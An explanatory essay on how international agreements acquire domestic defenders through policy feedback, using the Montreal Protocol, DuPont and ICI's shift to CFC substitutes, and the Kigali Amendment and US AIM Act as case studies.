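# How international agreements create domestic stakeholders who defend them

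## How an agreement can acquire defenders at home

Governments usually make international agreements for longer than they will hold office. A successor who dislikes an agreement can often leave by giving notice, or can stay and stop complying. No authority above the state can prevent either. *Elections and Political Polarisation* (Spycher, 2024) bases its analysis of climate treaties on this mismatch between long treaties and short electoral cycles. Yet some agreements last under governments that never liked them, partly because firms, public agencies or whole regions in the member countries have come to depend on them. How such groups arise matters to anyone who wants governments to keep promises about AI safety for longer than one term.

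States occasionally withdraw from international agreements and organisations. Melnick (2025), in *Domestic inequality, heterogeneous redistribution, and the globalization backlash*, counts 188 withdrawals from intergovernmental organisations between 1945 and 2014. The United States (10), Canada (9) and the United Kingdom (7) withdrew most often. Withdrawals rose from about two a year before 1980 to about three and a half a year afterwards, while the number of organisations also grew. Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025), in *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, add that Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, and that in 2020 the United Kingdom left the European Union and the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the first time.

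A domestic stakeholder is a group inside a country that gains from an international agreement and would lose if the country left or ignored it. An agreement is self-sustaining when its effects produce enough domestic support to keep it in force after the government that signed it has gone. In the more familiar case, a government complies because other states would otherwise retaliate, for example by raising tariffs or dropping their own side of the bargain. An agreement has domestic defenders if a government would face opposition at home for leaving it, even if no foreign government objected. The two pressures can mix, since a foreign tariff hurts particular exporters, who then complain to their own government.

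### How the process runs

An agreement can acquire defenders at home only if it changes the price of a product, a law, or the budget of a public body, however many countries have signed it. In response to such a change, a company might build a plant for the product that the new rule favours, a ministry might hire inspectors, or suppliers might form an association. They would then lose if the agreement ended. The company could not recover the money it spent on the plant if the rule went, and the inspectors' jobs exist only to apply the rule. When a government threatens to leave the agreement, these people lobby, sue and vote against it, or carry on as before without the government.

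Political scientists call the general process policy feedback. A policy, once in force, changes who has interests and power, and so changes later politics. The idea goes back at least to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in a 1935 book on the US tariff that "new policies create a new politics". *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993), the classic survey, takes its evidence mostly from welfare states and hardly any from treaties. Pierson observes that interest groups often form after a policy, to keep or enlarge what it gives them. American Civil War veterans organised to demand better pensions once Congress had begun making them more generous. In Sweden the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union. Union membership rose in the countries that chose this design.

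Pierson also describes a less visible effect, lock-in, in which people make commitments around a policy until the alternatives become impractical. US Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions. A switch to private saving would force one generation of workers to pay twice, for their parents' retirement and for their own, which Pierson gives as part of the reason Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. Margaret Thatcher could do much more in Britain. Labour and Conservative governments had alternated so often in the 1960s and 1970s that no earnings-related scheme had matured, so the double payment was a far smaller obstacle. This comparison is slightly worrying for treaties, because lock-in takes years of steady policy and a change of government in the early years can interrupt it.

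Pierson wrote in 1993 that his examples were illustrations and that scholars had not done the research to say how common such effects are. He rates the evidence as weakest on whether policies strengthen the government's own administrative bodies, so similar claims about treaty agencies call for caution. New policies also provoke opposition. The broad American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which helped push companies with little else in common into joint lobbies such as the Business Roundtable.

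Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, brought domestic groups into the study of treaty compliance. In her game-theoretic model, presented in *Why Comply?* (Dai 2005), a government's decision to comply depends on the electoral leverage and information of the groups that care about the outcome. Electoral leverage is roughly how much the government's hold on office depends on these groups, and information is how well they can tell whether the government is keeping its word. Dai illustrates the model with European agreements on acid rain. In this account, an international body with no power to punish can still matter because it can help people at home find out what their government is doing. *Compliance mechanisms* (Dai 2009) adds that even where institutions publish such information, those who use it to reward or punish are often not other states.

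Dai's argument applies whether or not the treaty created the group that supports it. People whose forests were dying before any treaty existed could still be a constituency for compliance. A self-sustaining agreement must also create new defenders or strengthen existing ones, and Pierson better explains how that happens. Elections favor whichever group is stronger, so if a treaty's opponents have more votes and better information, democracy makes compliance less likely.

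### Why the smaller sum can win

A few firms can prevail politically over a whole population. Suppose an agreement introduces a rule that earns five firms $200 million a year each but raises prices, so that 100 million households each lose $20 a year. Ignoring any public good the rule does, the firms gain $1 billion in total and the households lose $2 billion. The firms' interest is concentrated, meaning it falls heavily on a few organised actors, while the households' interest is diffuse, or spread thinly over many.

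Now a government proposes to scrap the rule, and a lobbying campaign could raise the rule's chance of surviving the coming year by ten percentage points. For one firm, that is worth a tenth of $200 million, so it could rationally spend up to $20 million on the campaign even if the other four paid nothing. All five together could justify spending up to $100 million.

A household on the other side would value a ten-point shift at $2, but it can't buy one for that amount. One letter to a legislator might move the odds by one in a million, which is worth two thousandths of a cent to the household, far less than the price of a stamp. Together, the households could justify spending $200 million, twice the firms' limit, but somebody would first have to reach all 100 million of them, and doing so at $2 each would use up the whole sum. The economist Mancur Olson set out this collective-action problem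 in 1965, and Pierson draws on Olson's work when he discusses how policies help groups overcome it.

One year is too short a horizon for most investments. If a firm expects the rule to last ten more years and discounts future money at 5% a year, its gains are worth about $1.54 billion today. A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that the rule lasts all ten years is then worth about $154 million. Suppose the firm can earn those gains only by building a $1 billion plant that has no other use. Before it builds, the rule is worth about $540 million to it, the gains minus the cost of the plant. After it builds, losing the rule would cost it the full $1.54 billion, because it can't recover the money spent on the plant. Building the plant therefore raises the most the firm would pay for the ten-point increase from about $54 million to about $154 million under the same rule.

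These are upper limits, and they don't show whether money can buy ten points. They also leave out running for office, which is a cheap way to reach 100 million households.

### Five levels of commitment

A national commitment exists at five levels, and a government can undo each one separately, so it is often a mistake to ask simply whether an agreement "survived" a hostile government.

| Level | What it consists of | How a hostile government can undo it |
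|---|---|---|
| Treaty membership | The country's legal status as a party | Give notice of withdrawal |
| Statute | Implementing legislation, the national law that turns a treaty duty into a duty under domestic law | Get the legislature to repeal or amend it |
| Agency rule | Detailed regulations from the implementing agency, the public body whose staff, budget and legal tasks come from carrying out the agreement | Rewrite the regulations, usually by a procedure that opponents can challenge in court |
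| Enforcement and budget | Inspections, penalties, staff and money | Stop inspecting, leave posts empty, ask for less money |
| Private conduct | What companies, universities and households actually do | Remove the prices or subsidies that made compliance pay |

A government can join an agreement and then break or obstruct it. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) point out in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and then reneged on it. Bowen and colleagues note that the United States began to obstruct appointments to the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system in 2016 while remaining a member. A government can also withdraw from a treaty while the statute stays on the books and the factories keep running as before.

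Defenders also differ in which level they can protect. A trade association with good lawyers may save an agency rule in court but be unable to help when the agency loses half its inspectors. A firm with a new plant protects private conduct by running the plant, at least while the product sells. Membership is the level newspapers report, and it can be the easiest to undo, since in some countries the executive alone can give notice of withdrawal.

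### Did the agreement create the interest?

All of this is hard to prove. Governments tend to join agreements that ask for what they already meant to do, so a good record of compliance may show only that the unwilling stayed out. A 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, about a working paper by Stephen Chaudoin, describes the view that institutions merely screen out the states least likely to comply. The same problem arises with domestic groups. If a company lobbied for a treaty because it expected to profit, its later defence of the treaty is no evidence that the treaty created its support, since its strong prior interest explains both why the treaty was signed and why it survived.

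A persuasive case has to show that a group's interest in defending an agreement arose, or at least grew, because of the agreement. The best evidence is a dated sequence in which a firm opposed a rule, invested after it took effect, and then fought its repeal. Nina Kelsey claims to find a sequence like this in her account of industry feedback under the ozone treaties. The date of signature is a poor dividing line, though, because companies read drafts. A company that builds a plant two years early because it expects a treaty is still responding to the treaty.

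Pierson suggests two ways of tracing the connection between a policy and the groups that defend it. A researcher can start from the policy and follow the money or access it gives to particular groups, or start from a group and work back to see whether government policy created the benefits that hold it together. He adds that showing lock-in probably requires a comparison case in which it did not occur, as Britain's pensions provide for America's. The comparison is especially important because when lock-in succeeds, politicians tend to stop proposing the alternative, and lobbies no longer have to oppose it. A study that counted only open fights would miss the safest agreements and give too much weight to those in danger.

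### Politicians who organise the losers

Chaudoin's other point, in Duck of Minerva's summary, is that the people who stand to lose from compliance can mobilise too. In the invented example they were too scattered to lobby, but each has a vote, and a candidate can appeal to all of them at once by promising to scrap the rule. Researchers have built several formal models of such elections, mostly about climate or trade agreements.

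Melnick asks why any politician would leave an agreement that makes the country richer. In an invented example of the model, national income is 105 inside the agreement and 100 outside. Half the voters lose from globalisation, and together they have 36.75 inside and 42 outside. The other half, the winners, have 68.25 inside and 58 outside. If the winners transferred 6 to the losers, both halves would be better off inside, with 62.25 and 42.75 respectively. In Melnick's model, some such bargain is always available in principle. But voters would not believe a candidate who promised the transfer while being ideologically averse to redistribution, so such a candidate offers the losers withdrawal instead. A more unequal division of the agreement's gains requires a larger transfer and makes exit a more attractive platform.

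The winners from an agreement also react when a candidate proposes to leave it. In *Why Exit from International Agreements?* (Melnick 2023), an earlier draft in which the politician's handicap was incompetence rather than ideology, the winners normally back the candidate who taxes them less. If that candidate proposes to leave, they switch to the rival who will tax them more but stay. In the draft's numerical illustration, they have so much to lose that the candidate who would stay keeps the electoral advantage. This suggests that an agreement's domestic stakeholders can go unnoticed until someone threatens their interests. The data are consistent with this account but don't test it. Of the 188 recorded withdrawals, 127 were from economic organisations, and since about 1970 democracies have withdrawn more often than other states.

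Battaglini and Harstad find that the government which signs a treaty may prefer it to be fragile. Suppose a green party puts the burden of complying at 4, the median voter at 6 and a brown party at 9 (invented numbers again), and that breaking the treaty brings a sanction. With a sanction above 9, both parties would comply, and voters would have no reason, on this issue, to prefer either. A green government can gain votes by setting the sanction just under 9, because the brown party would then break the treaty while the median voter would still rather comply. A brown government can gain votes by setting it just above 4, because the green party would then comply while the median voter would rather break the treaty. In both cases the treaty is weak, since it holds only if the green party wins.

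In this model, investment can replace the sanction. Clean technology lowers the cost of compliance for everybody, and enough of it would make even the brown party comply, which is the closest these models come to a self-sustaining agreement. But a government that cares enough about re-election invests less than that, because it could not set itself apart from a rival who would also keep the treaty. Battaglini and Harstad call their evidence preliminary, and the model contains no firms that lobby, so it may overstate politicians' control over investment. Still, it gives a reason why governments might decline to create defenders when they could.

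Spycher separates "consensus" treaties, which either party would ratify, from "differentiation" treaties, which only one would. A brown government can write a consensus treaty fairly easily, since the greens will accept most of what it offers. A green government can do so only when the parties are not far apart. Otherwise, it has to lower its ambitions or risk losing everything at the next election. Her example is the Kyoto Protocol, which the Clinton administration negotiated knowing that the Senate would probably reject it, and which George W. Bush then declined to ratify. The legal scholar Jide Nzelibe goes further and treats some trade agreements as products of partisan conflict from the start.

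Foreign governments can also help an agreement acquire defenders. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model (*Reelection and Renegotiation*, 2018), a foreign government facing a friendly partner may offer better terms than it needs to secure a signature, because generous terms give voters something to protect and make them more likely to re-elect the friendly party. Harsh terms can make them less likely to do so. Greece's centre-left PASOK government accepted the terms of the country's first bailout in 2010 and lost 119 seats at the next election. Syriza, which had opposed the terms throughout, took office in January 2015 and immediately reopened the negotiations.

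## Chemical firms and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement to have gained the support of an industry that had fought it. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. The most important of these chemicals were the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the Protocol with halting 99% of world production of such substances. All four of them had worked in the field, but few people dispute that the Protocol succeeded. Scholars disagree about why the chemical companies accepted it and how far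 the treaty itself changed their minds.

### DuPont's twelve years of opposition

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger, but warned that the affected industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* went further and suggested that the two chemists were KGB agents, as Andersen and colleagues recall.

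DuPont began losing customers before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFCs from its spray cans. Other brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. US agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Most European governments did not, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. Idle capacity then kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's CFC division made an after-tax profit of about 1.6% of sales between 1974 and 1979, and about 3% in the early 1980s.

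DuPont did look for substitutes for CFCs, spending some $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists found several candidates, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend regulation beyond aerosols, DuPont helped to found a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist it. The lobby had little to do, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

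### The reversal of 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which no model had predicted. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer two months earlier, but it set no limits on CFCs. After the discovery of the ozone hole, EPA officials began saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began their own evaluation. They concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

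That September the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont, which had waited for the Alliance to speak, did the same. DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but it backed a worldwide limit because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It also said that alternatives "could be introduced in volume in a time-frame of roughly five years" if there were incentives. Companies would need that time for toxicity tests, new plants and changes to customers' equipment, and neither the market nor regulation had yet given anyone a reason to start. The five-year estimate weakened the industry's case for delay, since governments could now plan a phase-out without being told that it was impossible.

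### What a global rule offered a producer with substitutes

CFCs were a bulk commodity, and DuPont had to give large customers steep discounts. The substitutes were harder to make, so only a few large companies could expect to produce them, at low volume and high margins. Maxwell and Briscoe give a projected price of five to ten times that of the common CFCs. In 1987, an EPA team of experts estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. No customer would pay so much more for substitutes while CFCs were still available.

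Once CFCs were gone, customers could easily afford the more expensive substitutes. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains half a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram (the weight and the price of the refrigerator are invented). The CFCs cost the manufacturer 75 cents. A substitute at five times the price would cost $3.75, adding $3, or 0.6%, to the price of the refrigerator. The buyer would barely notice, but the chemical company would take in five times as much per kilogram. The losses were spread across many buyers, while the gains went to fewer than half a dozen major producers.

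The rule had to be global because a national one would have given business to European producers, as the aerosol ban had. DuPont made its support for the Protocol depend on assurances from US officials that those producers would gain no advantage from it. DuPont also needed a rule before it could sensibly invest in substitutes. Developing each one required complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, and a company that built the plant while its rivals still sold CFCs would have had no buyers. Even a freeze on CFCs helped, because a customer planning to expand would hesitate to depend on a chemical whose supply could not grow.

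The Protocol's ban on trade with non-members further protected such investments. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989. A ban on exports to non-members followed in 1993. Members also listed products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, so that they could refuse to import those too. A non-member could be exempted from the bans only by showing that it met the same limits as members.

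Without these measures, a producer might have moved an old CFC plant to a non-member country and shipped the output back. With them, the plant could sell only to other non-members, few of which were attractive markets, because almost all the large producing and consuming countries had signed at the start. The ban also gave exporters in non-member countries a reason to want their governments to join. Andersen and colleagues note that much of the CFC use in developing countries was in factories that multinationals owned or that made goods for rich countries. But trade bans need political support to be adopted. Kelsey (2014) points out in *The Green Spiral* that climate negotiators discussed similar measures and could not find enough support for them.

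### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Protocol in September 1987. It required them to freeze production of five CFCs and then halve it over about ten years. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years rather than the EPA's ten, and accepted the treaty partly because it expected stricter domestic rules otherwise. The company was still not ready to give up CFCs. Early in 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its old pledge to stop making the chemicals if they proved harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

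On 15 March a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Nine days later DuPont called for a total phase-out of CFCs. The Los Angeles Times, in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988), put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, and noted that Heckert had ruled out a halt only three weeks before. DuPont could afford to lose the business, which according to Falkner made up 2% of its revenue in 1987 and had below-average margins.

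DuPont increased its spending on CFC substitutes to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. By June 1990 the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, understood that it had invested nearly $250 million, and by 1993 the company put the total at more than $500 million. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to set an earlier end date for CFC production, and President George H. W. Bush soon announced that US production would stop by the end of 1995.

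The treaty tightened over the same years and came to cover hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use on soil. The dates below apply to industrial countries.

| Meeting | CFCs | HCFCs | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by the end of the 1990s | No limit | No limit |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Voluntary end by 2040, if possible by 2020 | No limit |
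| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End nearly all by 2020, the rest by 2030 | Freeze at the 1991 level from 1995 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | End by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment | End by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | No change | No change | End by 2005, apart from exemptions |

### The US statute and the national ozone offices

In 1990, the US Congress put the treaty into domestic law by adding Title VI to the Clean Air Act. Title VI has its own phase-out dates, so making CFCs would still be illegal if a president took the country out of the Protocol. It also requires the EPA to speed up the schedule if the treaty's members do, or if new science or substitutes justify it. Where the statute and the treaty conflict, the stricter rule applies.

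Title VI also affects businesses other than chemical producers. It forbids technicians to vent refrigerant when they repair equipment, which gave repair shops a reason to buy recovery machines and train staff. It also has the EPA decide which substitutes are acceptable for which uses, which made a place on the agency's list valuable to manufacturers. Chemical producers did not always get what they wanted. DuPont told Congress that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment, but Congress limited them anyway, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used HCFC. A separate tax on CFCs took part of the extra profit that producers could have made from scarcity.

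Developing countries had much less reason to join. Rich countries had used more than 80% of the CFCs, and Western companies owned the substitutes. In London in 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. For example, the Fund can pay for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to work with a substitute, but not for enlarging the factory. The developing countries also wanted to require companies to license their technology, but the industrial countries refused, which was in DuPont's interest.

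The Fund also pays for national ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. A typical office has a handful of officials and is usually part of the environment ministry. They collect the import and consumption figures that the treaty requires, help license importers, train customs officers and prepare requests for more money from the Fund. Their jobs depend on the treaty, and because much of the money comes from abroad, a finance minister would save little by closing the office. How much influence they have is less clear. Pierson's caution about such claims applies here, and a small office that depends on foreign grants probably could not stop a determined president.

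### Profit, science or the threat of regulation

DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. The timing partly supports this explanation, since the company acted soon after the NASA panel reported. But Falkner notes that the report was not conclusive and did not make any particular policy necessary. Producers could have kept insisting that the 50% cut was a reasonable compromise, as most of the user industries did. The scientific explanation is even weaker for 1986, when researchers were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Aircraft measurements settled chlorine's role only after governments had signed the Protocol.

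Maxwell and Briscoe stress profit instead, and treat 1986 as the turning point and the 1988 announcement as only speeding up a change already under way. They report that DuPont officials denied that expiring patents had influenced the company, a popular theory at the time. Their account of the company's hopes is convincing, but producers earned less than it had hoped. DuPont planned to replace CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards and the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards, and world use of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

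European aerosol makers also passed over HCFCs and switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such systems had 90% of the German household market. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting substances had moved to other fluorinated chemicals. DuPont therefore gained less from the treaty than people sometimes claim, but it may still have supported the treaty for profit, since nobody could have known in 1986 how few would make that move.

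Falkner calls the treaty a second-best solution for the producers, who had fought regulation for over a decade and then tried to make it less burdensome. Only companies could say which substitutes were feasible and when, so they had real influence over the timetable. Falkner calls this influence "technological power" and thinks that disputes among firms limited it. Producers kept the most influence where their customers depended on them, as in commercial refrigeration, and lost it in electronics. Users could also prolong CFC production. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that still needed them. To the embarrassment of everyone involved, the US government then asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

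In the early 1980s, DuPont already had poor margins and a list of candidate substitutes, but it cut the research. Neither profit nor technology had changed much by 1986, but the ozone hole had been discovered and strict American regulation had become more likely. So the profit motive seems to explain what kind of rule DuPont wanted once it expected to face one, and the threat of regulation explains why it wanted any rule at all. Maxwell and Briscoe come close to this view themselves when they write that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary.

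### Did the treaty create its own supporters?

DuPont changed its position a year before anyone signed the Protocol, so it is an awkward example of a treaty creating its own support. Kelsey looks at what happened to the other producers afterwards. Her "green spiral" starts with a weak first rule. Companies adapt by building plants for substitutes, which gives them a financial stake in the rule. They then lobby less against regulation, or lobby for it, so governments can agree on stricter limits at the next meeting, which leads to more building. Kelsey gives little weight to research spending because it costs less than a factory and is much easier to shelve than a half-built one. DuPont and ICI both shelved their research in the early 1980s.

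If the spiral is real, companies should invest between negotiations, and each government's position should follow what its own companies have built. Britain and France provide the best test. Both opposed strict limits before Montreal. Afterwards Britain's ICI started work on a £30 million plant for HFC-134a, one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. France's Atochem moved slowly, and French commentators thought it was more interested in using the treaty's exceptions. By the London meeting of 1990, Britain had come to support tighter controls, while France still resisted them. The political scientist Markus Jachtenfuchs, writing in 1990, observed that the British government softened its position only after ICI had dropped its opposition to further cuts.

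Between the London meeting in 1990 and the Copenhagen meeting in 1992, the other big producers caught up, apart from Hoechst in Germany. They built so much capacity that HFC-134a went unsold, and in 1992 a DuPont official said openly that a faster phase-out of CFCs would help demand for it. The French producer Atochem was running its new plant below capacity, and France stopped objecting to a faster phase-out. The Copenhagen meeting moved the final date for CFCs from 2000 to 1996 with little argument.

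Science alone does not easily explain this pattern, since ministers in London and Paris could read the same reports. But Kelsey's case also has gaps. Germany turned in favour of regulation in 1986, before Hoechst had any interest in it, which she attributes to the unusual strength of green politics there. Her comparison also rests on a handful of governments and one treaty. ICI had identified HFC-134a as promising by 1976 and kept its pilot plant, so its head start could explain both its early investment and Britain's early change of position. And if ICI invested because it expected stricter rules in 1990, the investment was partly a result of those rules as well as a cause of them. Kelsey accepts that causation is hard to prove here.

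Even so, ICI fits the idea of a created stakeholder better than DuPont does. ICI fought the treaty, invested after governments had signed it, and asked for stronger controls in November 1988. Andersen and colleagues remember it as obstructive even after the signing. That is compatible with Kelsey's account, in which the company still questioned the science in its publicity while its engineers worked on the substitute.

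Methyl bromide is her contrasting case. It entered the negotiations only in 1992, and the earlier rounds had not affected the farmers who needed it. Scientists and the public were as worried about ozone as before, but governments could agree only on a freeze. This suggests that support has to build up industry by industry. It is not a clean test, because farmers differ from chemical companies in other ways. They had no profitable substitute of their own to sell, and agriculture is a powerful lobby in many countries.

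### What the producers got in return

Companies defend the version of a rule that they have invested in. DuPont and Atochem had invested in HCFCs and argued that an early ban would scare off investors and keep customers on CFCs for longer. The argument had some merit, since HCFCs do far less damage than CFCs. In 1989 the EPA assured the industry that the US government would protect HCFC-22 in the coming negotiations. The London meeting then set a voluntary end date as late as 2040, and the Copenhagen meeting allowed some uses until 2030. Before the 1995 meeting, the treaty's technical panel judged that a 2015 phase-out was feasible but too expensive, because much of the cooling equipment would last well beyond that date. Governments settled on 2020, plus the ten-year extension for servicing.

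Producers split again over HCFCs. ICI had moved almost directly to HFCs and had little reason to protect HCFCs, which Germany was banning. The European Community, with France dissenting, therefore pressed for a faster HCFC phaseout, while the United States held out for delay. These positions were nearly the reverse of those they had held in the mid-1980s. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, and governments did not add them to the treaty until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

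Growers who used methyl bromide won both a later phaseout and a restriction on the EPA. Under Title VI, the agency had scheduled a phaseout of the chemical for 2001. That would have put American growers at a disadvantage, so the United States sought international limits. DuPont had reasoned the same way about CFCs, but the growers preferred no limits on the chemical. After the treaty's members agreed on a 2005 phaseout, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1998 to delay the American phaseout to the same year and barred the EPA from moving faster than the treaty.

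The treaty also allowed "critical use" exemptions where losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible alternative existed. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The limits did not apply to quarantine fumigation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA over the exemptions. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions made at meetings of the treaty's members were not law that American courts could enforce. The exempted amounts then shrank, and the last American exemptions covered 2016.

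### How the five levels held

No administration from Reagan's to Biden's withdrew the United States from the Protocol, so the case provides little evidence about an all-out attack on membership. The Reagan administration came closest in 1985, when it considered pulling out of the Vienna Convention at the last minute. Kelsey, drawing on Benedick's memoir, reports that American industrialists who backed an agreement on research helped prevent this. Agency rules did badly while no company wanted them, and the EPA's 1980 proposal to regulate more than aerosols came to nothing under Reagan.

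Republicans tried to weaken the statute in 1995, after winning control of Congress. Tom DeLay, the House majority whip, introduced a bill to repeal the ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act, and John Doolittle, a congressman from California, introduced another to delay the end of CFC production until 2000. Neither became law. By then producers had spent heavily on substitutes and were closing CFC plants, so the move away from CFCs would probably have continued in new equipment even if the bills had passed. It was less secure in old equipment, as the carmakers had shown. Congress loosened the statute for methyl bromide in 1998, and the EPA's rules then allowed the exemptions. The House also passed a spending bill in 1995 that would have cut the EPA's budget by about a third, with especially deep cuts to enforcement, and President Clinton vetoed the final bill that December. Because a veto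 stopped the bill, the episode provides little evidence of how well DuPont or ICI would have defended funding for enforcement.

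## Refrigerant makers and the phase-down of HFCs

HFCs, which partly replaced CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. A kilogram of a typical HFC traps hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, a ratio known as its global warming potential. *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) attributes the large rise in HFC use to the Montreal Protocol.

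In October 2016 the Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the treaty to HFCs. The Kigali Amendment commits them to cut production and consumption by 80–85% by 2047, according to the Syracuse Law Review. Industrial countries have to start first, and China has more time. The treaty's earlier limits on other chemicals had made HFCs popular, and companies that had built HFC plants as a result stood to lose from the amendment.

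### Why American manufacturers wanted a limit

By 2016 HFCs were old products that many companies could make cheaply, much as CFCs had been thirty years earlier. Two American companies, Honeywell and Chemours (which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015), held patents on hydrofluoroolefins, or HFOs, which break down quickly in the air and so cause little warming. Equipment makers had designed machines that used HFOs, blends of HFOs and HFCs, or carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. All these companies could expect to sell more if governments everywhere limited HFCs. The old CFC lobby, renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, supported the Kigali Amendment. So did the equipment makers' trade association, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI).

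These companies also had a legal problem in the United States. In 2015 the Obama administration's EPA banned some uses of HFCs under the part of the Clean Air Act that deals with substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Two HFC producers sued: Mexichem Fluor, which owned ICI's former fluorochemicals business, and Arkema, the successor to Atochem. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not use this law to make companies replace a chemical that does not deplete ozone, so an American limit on HFCs now required a new statute.

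In 2018 AHRI and the Alliance published an estimate that joining the Kigali Amendment would add 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027 and $5 billion a year in exports. The two associations had commissioned the study, so its figures are better evidence of what the industry hoped to gain, or wanted senators to believe, than of what the amendment would do.

### The AIM Act and the Senate vote

The first Trump administration did not send the amendment to the Senate. In March 2020 its EPA also withdrew the rules that made owners of large cooling systems repair HFC leaks. Nine months later President Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, or AIM Act, which Congress had attached to a year-end bill that funded the federal government and pandemic relief. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he cared about HFCs. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*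 (Chemnick, 2026) attributes the Act's unusual support from both parties to the fact that companies in many parts of the country made alternatives to HFCs.

The Act requires the EPA to cut American production and consumption of HFCs to 15% of a baseline by 2036. The agency issues tradable allowances, which companies need to make or import the chemicals. The supply first fell to 10% below the baseline, is now 40% below it, and must fall to 70% below it in 2029. The Act also stopped states from making new rules on certain uses of HFCs for at least five years, which gave manufacturers one national market to design for.

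President Biden ordered the State Department to seek the Senate's consent to the amendment a week after taking office. The Senate gave it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, above the 64 needed for a two-thirds majority of those voting. Biden's party and its allies had 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted in favour. The United States ratified the amendment that October. Ratification added little to what the AIM Act already required of American companies. It also protected their exports, because the amendment bans trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033.

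### What the EPA could choose

The AIM Act requires the EPA to make the overall cut in HFCs, but a separate provision states only that the agency "may by rule restrict" them in particular kinds of equipment. The overall cut uses allowances to limit how much of the chemicals enters the market, while an equipment rule determines which refrigerants a supermarket's next cooling system may contain. The Kigali Amendment requires the overall cut but sets no equipment deadlines, so a government can relax its own deadlines without breaking the treaty.

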